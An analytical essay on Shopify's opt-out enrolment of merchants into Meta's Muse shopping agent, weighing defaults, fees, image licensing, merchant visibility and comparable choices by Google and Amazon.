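Shopify made most of its argument for default enrolment before Muse existed. In the company's presentation of Agentic Storefronts, Vanessa Lee, a vice-president of product, said that new shopping experiences were appearing every few weeks and that Shopify would make sure its merchants were present in them. On this view, a small shop that had to find and approve every new AI service would join most of them late or not at all. Owners who disagree can switch Meta off in the Shopify admin.

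This is a reasonable argument for some kind of default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 store owners never open their settings, and that 70 of them would want to be in Muse if they thought about it. Shopify would give 70 stores the wrong setting if it left Meta off, but only 30 if it turned Meta on.

Leaving a store out by mistake and including one by mistake can do different amounts of harm, which a simple count of who is happy with the default doesn't measure. A store left out may miss a few orders until its owner joins. Being included also does little harm to most shops, but for an illustrator who sells prints, it can mean that Meta has received pictures under a licence that continues after the store leaves.

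The argument for a default also doesn't justify starting to share on the day of the announcement. Meta probably wanted to keep Muse quiet until its launch, so Shopify may not have been free to name it earlier. But Shopify could have announced the channel on 8 September, emailed merchants, and started sharing two weeks later for those who had not declined. Stores would have missed two weeks of recommendations, at a time when Shop Pay was probably not yet generally available in Muse. Meta would have lost more, because its new agent would have launched without the Catalog's products.

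Merchants who dislike the Meta channel can turn it off, but Shopify's documentation describes no similar setting for the browser agents that gained access to its checkout on 28 September. McSaveney quotes Shopify's assurance that these tools don't "require merchant configuration", which the company meant as a convenience.

### The relationship with the customer

TIC's en la Web argues that the shop no longer owns the relationship with the customer. A shopper who comes from Muse has not seen the home page or browsed the accessories, because Muse has already narrowed the choice. If the shopper decides not to buy, the merchant may never know there was a chance of a sale.

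The usual reply is that the merchant remains the legal seller. Hasmord similarly says that the "front door" has moved but the checkout has not.

Hasmord's description fits a referral better than a purchase inside Muse. When the shopper pays on the store's website, the merchant can suggest add-ons such as socks and invite the customer to join a mailing list. In direct checkout, the merchant gets the order but may not get the customer's consent to marketing. The merchant also has the responsibilities of the legal seller as well as the rights, and TIC's en la Web points out that these include answering the customer's email when Muse has promised something that wasn't in the listing.

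An owner can deal with much of this by turning off direct checkout and keeping the listing. Shoppers will still arrive at one product without having seen the rest of the store, as visitors who click on a shopping ad already do. Most merchants accept this with ads because some of those visitors would never have come otherwise.

A setting does less to address the worry about dependence. TIC's en la Web compares Shopify to a company that builds a motorway, only for Meta to add another toll booth, and asks what a merchant would do if Meta changed the rules, as marketplaces have done. So far, these sales carry no extra fee. Shero Commerce's *Commerce Jam August 2026 Edition* (2026) reports that Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, confirmed on an earnings call that orders from AI agents have the same economics as orders from the online store, with no new fees. He spoke before Meta joined,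 and Shopify's terms allow it to introduce a fee later.

How much this matters depends on the share of sales that comes through the channel. If our seller gets 40 of 400 monthly orders from Muse, a bad rule change would be annoying, but the seller could leave. If the figure were 300, the seller would have to accept almost any change. Most shops probably get a much smaller share than that, since AI orders were still growing from a small base in the third quarter, according to Indig. The risk TIC's en la Web describes could become serious over several years. It gives a small shop good reason to keep building a mailing list and a website that people visit directly, though little reason to leave Muse this winter.

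### Whether the distribution is free

Supporters of the default can also say that Shopify put merchants' products in front of Muse's users at no extra charge. A new shop normally has to pay for advertising or wait months for search engines to send it visitors.

TIC's en la Web reports a debate over whether agentic commerce is distribution or disguised "retail media". Retail media is advertising that a shop or marketplace sells to the brands it stocks, such as a sponsored place at the top of its search results. The commentary also raises the suspicion that Muse might favour products because of their margins or commercial agreements that merchants don't know about.

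Seven weeks later, Shopify gave that suspicion some support. *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent* (Manic, 2026) reports that Shopify pays the company behind an AI agent 0.3% of the value of orders for promoted products, and that stores can add more. On a $75 shoe, 0.3% is about 23 cents. That alone is too little to change much, but a competitor who adds several dollars gives the agent's maker a real reason to favor their shoe.

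None of this shows that Meta takes such payments or that Muse ranks products by them. At launch, Meta did not announce any way for a business to buy a better position. A merchant can fairly call Muse free for now, while watching for signs that paid listings are displacing unpaid ones. If our seller's orders from Muse fall sharply while the price, stock and listing stay the same, the cause could be paid competition, a change in Meta's ranking or chance.

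### Photographs and product text

The commentators say less about the reuse of creative work, although it may be the hardest part of enrolment to undo. TIC's en la Web comes closest to discussing it when it calls the product listing "raw material" for Meta's agent, but it is mainly concerned that Muse decides what to show and how to summarise it. Shopify's contract allows the company to pass a merchant's photographs and designs on to Meta, which is a separate problem.

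The best reply is that a shop can't sell online without letting others display its pictures. Search engines show them, and a merchant who advertises on Instagram already gives them to Meta. Shopify needs some permission to send product photographs to Muse, and few shoppers would buy a product they couldn't see. The merchant also keeps ownership of the pictures.

That reply justifies a licence to show products to shoppers, but not one as broad or as lasting as Shopify's. A shop willing to let Muse display its work might still object to the terms. This is a minor point for the shoe seller, whose photographs have little value apart from selling the shoe. A shop that sells patterns, prints or photographs has a much stronger objection, which turning the channel off later doesn't fully resolve.

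### Checking what Muse says

Merchants can't read the conversations in which Muse describes their products. TIC's en la Web asks how many conversations mentioned the brand but ended without a click, and how often Muse recommended a competitor because the competitor's data was better organised. It also asks who decides what is relevant when an agent reduces a 300-word description to one sentence.

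Shopify's answer is the reporting it gives merchants. When it introduced Agentic Storefronts, it told them they would get "full visibility into what's happening", including which AI channel each order came from, search trends and the topics customers asked about. In May, Shopify announced in its note on the new admin page that merchants could see which queries they rank for and get recommendations for improving their product data.

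These tools would help our seller. If the report shows that the shoe ranks for "wide running shoes" but not for "gravel running shoes", the seller can add the missing detail to the listing. But the tools don't address the question TIC's en la Web is asking, because a list of queries doesn't show that Muse told a shopper the shoe was waterproof, or that it advised someone to buy another brand. "Full visibility" is therefore too strong.

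Privacy is one reason for the gap. Shoppers tell Muse about their health, budget and families, and few would want a merchant to read the transcript. Shopify and Meta could offer merchants something narrower, such as the sentences Muse most often uses to describe a product, without the shopper's side of the conversation. A merchant could then spot a false claim without learning who received it.

Until then, owners have to check Muse's answers themselves. The shoe seller can ask Muse once a month about the shoe's material, width and return policy, and compare the answers with the listing. Customer emails can also reveal errors. If three buyers in a month complain that the shoe isn't waterproof, and the website never said it was, the claim probably came from Muse.

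Default enrolment has one advantage for accuracy, because Shopify Catalog data is usually more current than scraped pages. The worst case in the Spanish commentary is that Muse recommends a best-selling product at an outdated price for a month after a synchronisation failure. That could happen, but Shopify Catalog exists partly to prevent it. Muse could still summarise a product description badly, even with current prices and stock data.

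### How Google and Amazon set their defaults

Mark Neely, an adviser in Sydney, wrote on 24 September about two other decisions from the same month, Amazon's to block Muse and Google's to enrol Shopify's merchants. The post doesn't mention Shopify's decision to share products with Meta, so it is only indirectly a reaction to that default. Neely argues more generally that power now lies with whoever sets the default on the service through which an agent reaches a customer.

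| Decision | If the merchant does nothing | What the merchant can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify adds Meta as an AI channel | Meta receives eligible products, and some can be sold inside Muse | Change the settings in the Shopify admin |
| Google opens its AI checkout to Shopify stores | Google includes eligible products automatically | Turn it off by hand |
| Amazon's Buy for Me agent shops at other retailers | The agent can buy from the retailer's own website | Notice it, then email Amazon |
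| Amazon blocks Muse | Muse can't shop on Amazon | Nothing, because Amazon decides for its whole site |

Google's default is the most similar to Shopify's. Earlier in 2026, merchants had to apply for Google's approval to use the same checkout. In September, Google told Shopify merchants that their products were eligible and that it had included them automatically, so those who didn't want to take part had to opt out. Hutt describes this as a setting Google switched on for eligible stores in the United States. An owner who has just reviewed Meta's settings should check Google's too.

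Buy for Me gives retailers less control than either. Shopify has a contract with its merchants and a control panel they already use. A retailer whose products Amazon's agent buys may have no Amazon account, and Neely says the retailer has to notice what is happening before it can write to opt out. An owner might first learn of it from an order with an unfamiliar email address.

According to Neely, Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse away from its store, Meta declined, and Amazon then blocked Muse. Shoppers who try to use Muse there now see a warning about unauthorised agents. Amazon said that outside agents should respect a service provider's decision about whether to take part, but Neely points out that Amazon's own Buy for Me doesn't follow this principle with other retailers.

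Meta refused to keep Muse out when Amazon asked, so a small Shopify merchant has little hope of persuading it by email. Shopify's switch controls only the data Shopify supplies, and Muse can still visit the merchant's public website. Amazon could respond with a technical block, but few small shops could build or maintain one.

Albu sees a divide between platforms that let outside agents in and platforms that keep them out. In both cases, the platform made the first decision for its merchants. Hutchinson notes that Amazon's block on Muse covers Amazon's retailers as well as its products, so a brand that wanted Muse's customers to find its products on Amazon lost that chance. Shopify's automatic enrolment can also override a merchant's wishes, but it at least lets individual stores leave.

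Neely goes too far in concluding that other companies' defaults now govern all online sellers, with or without their agreement. Some businesses did choose, including merchants who turned off the managed setting months before Muse appeared. But he sensibly closes by advising sellers to check which AI channels are selling their products, and whether they chose this or never touched the setting.

### Will merchants change the setting?

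TIC's en la Web argues that most merchants don't open advanced settings until something goes wrong, so most stores keep the default. The podcast episode about ChatGPT claims that most merchants have no idea Shopify enrolled them. Neither gives a figure for how many stores were unaware or opted out.

Research on defaults makes the prediction plausible. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a large American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. After the change, 86% of new employees participated, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it. Many of the enrolled employees also kept the savings rate and investment fund the company had picked, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

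The second finding is more useful here because the managed setting also combines several choices. An owner who likes being in Muse may keep direct checkout and future enrolment only because they came with it.

Merchants differ from those employees in ways that could push the result in either direction. A shop owner watches sales closely and may investigate when an order arrives under Meta's name. But employees see a payroll deduction on every payslip, while an owner whose store gets no orders from Muse may never have a reason to open the Agentic page. The default probably has the most effect on shops that get the fewest orders from Muse.

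Even a published opt-out rate would be easy to misread without knowing how many merchants had seen the setting. Imagine 1,000 eligible stores, of which 50 have turned Meta off. Shopify could say that 95% of merchants chose to stay. If 900 owners had seen the setting, that figure would be fairly good evidence of approval, because only about 6% of them would have opted out. If only 100 had seen it, half of them would have opted out, although owners who go looking for the setting may be unusually worried about AI, so their choices wouldn't represent all merchants.
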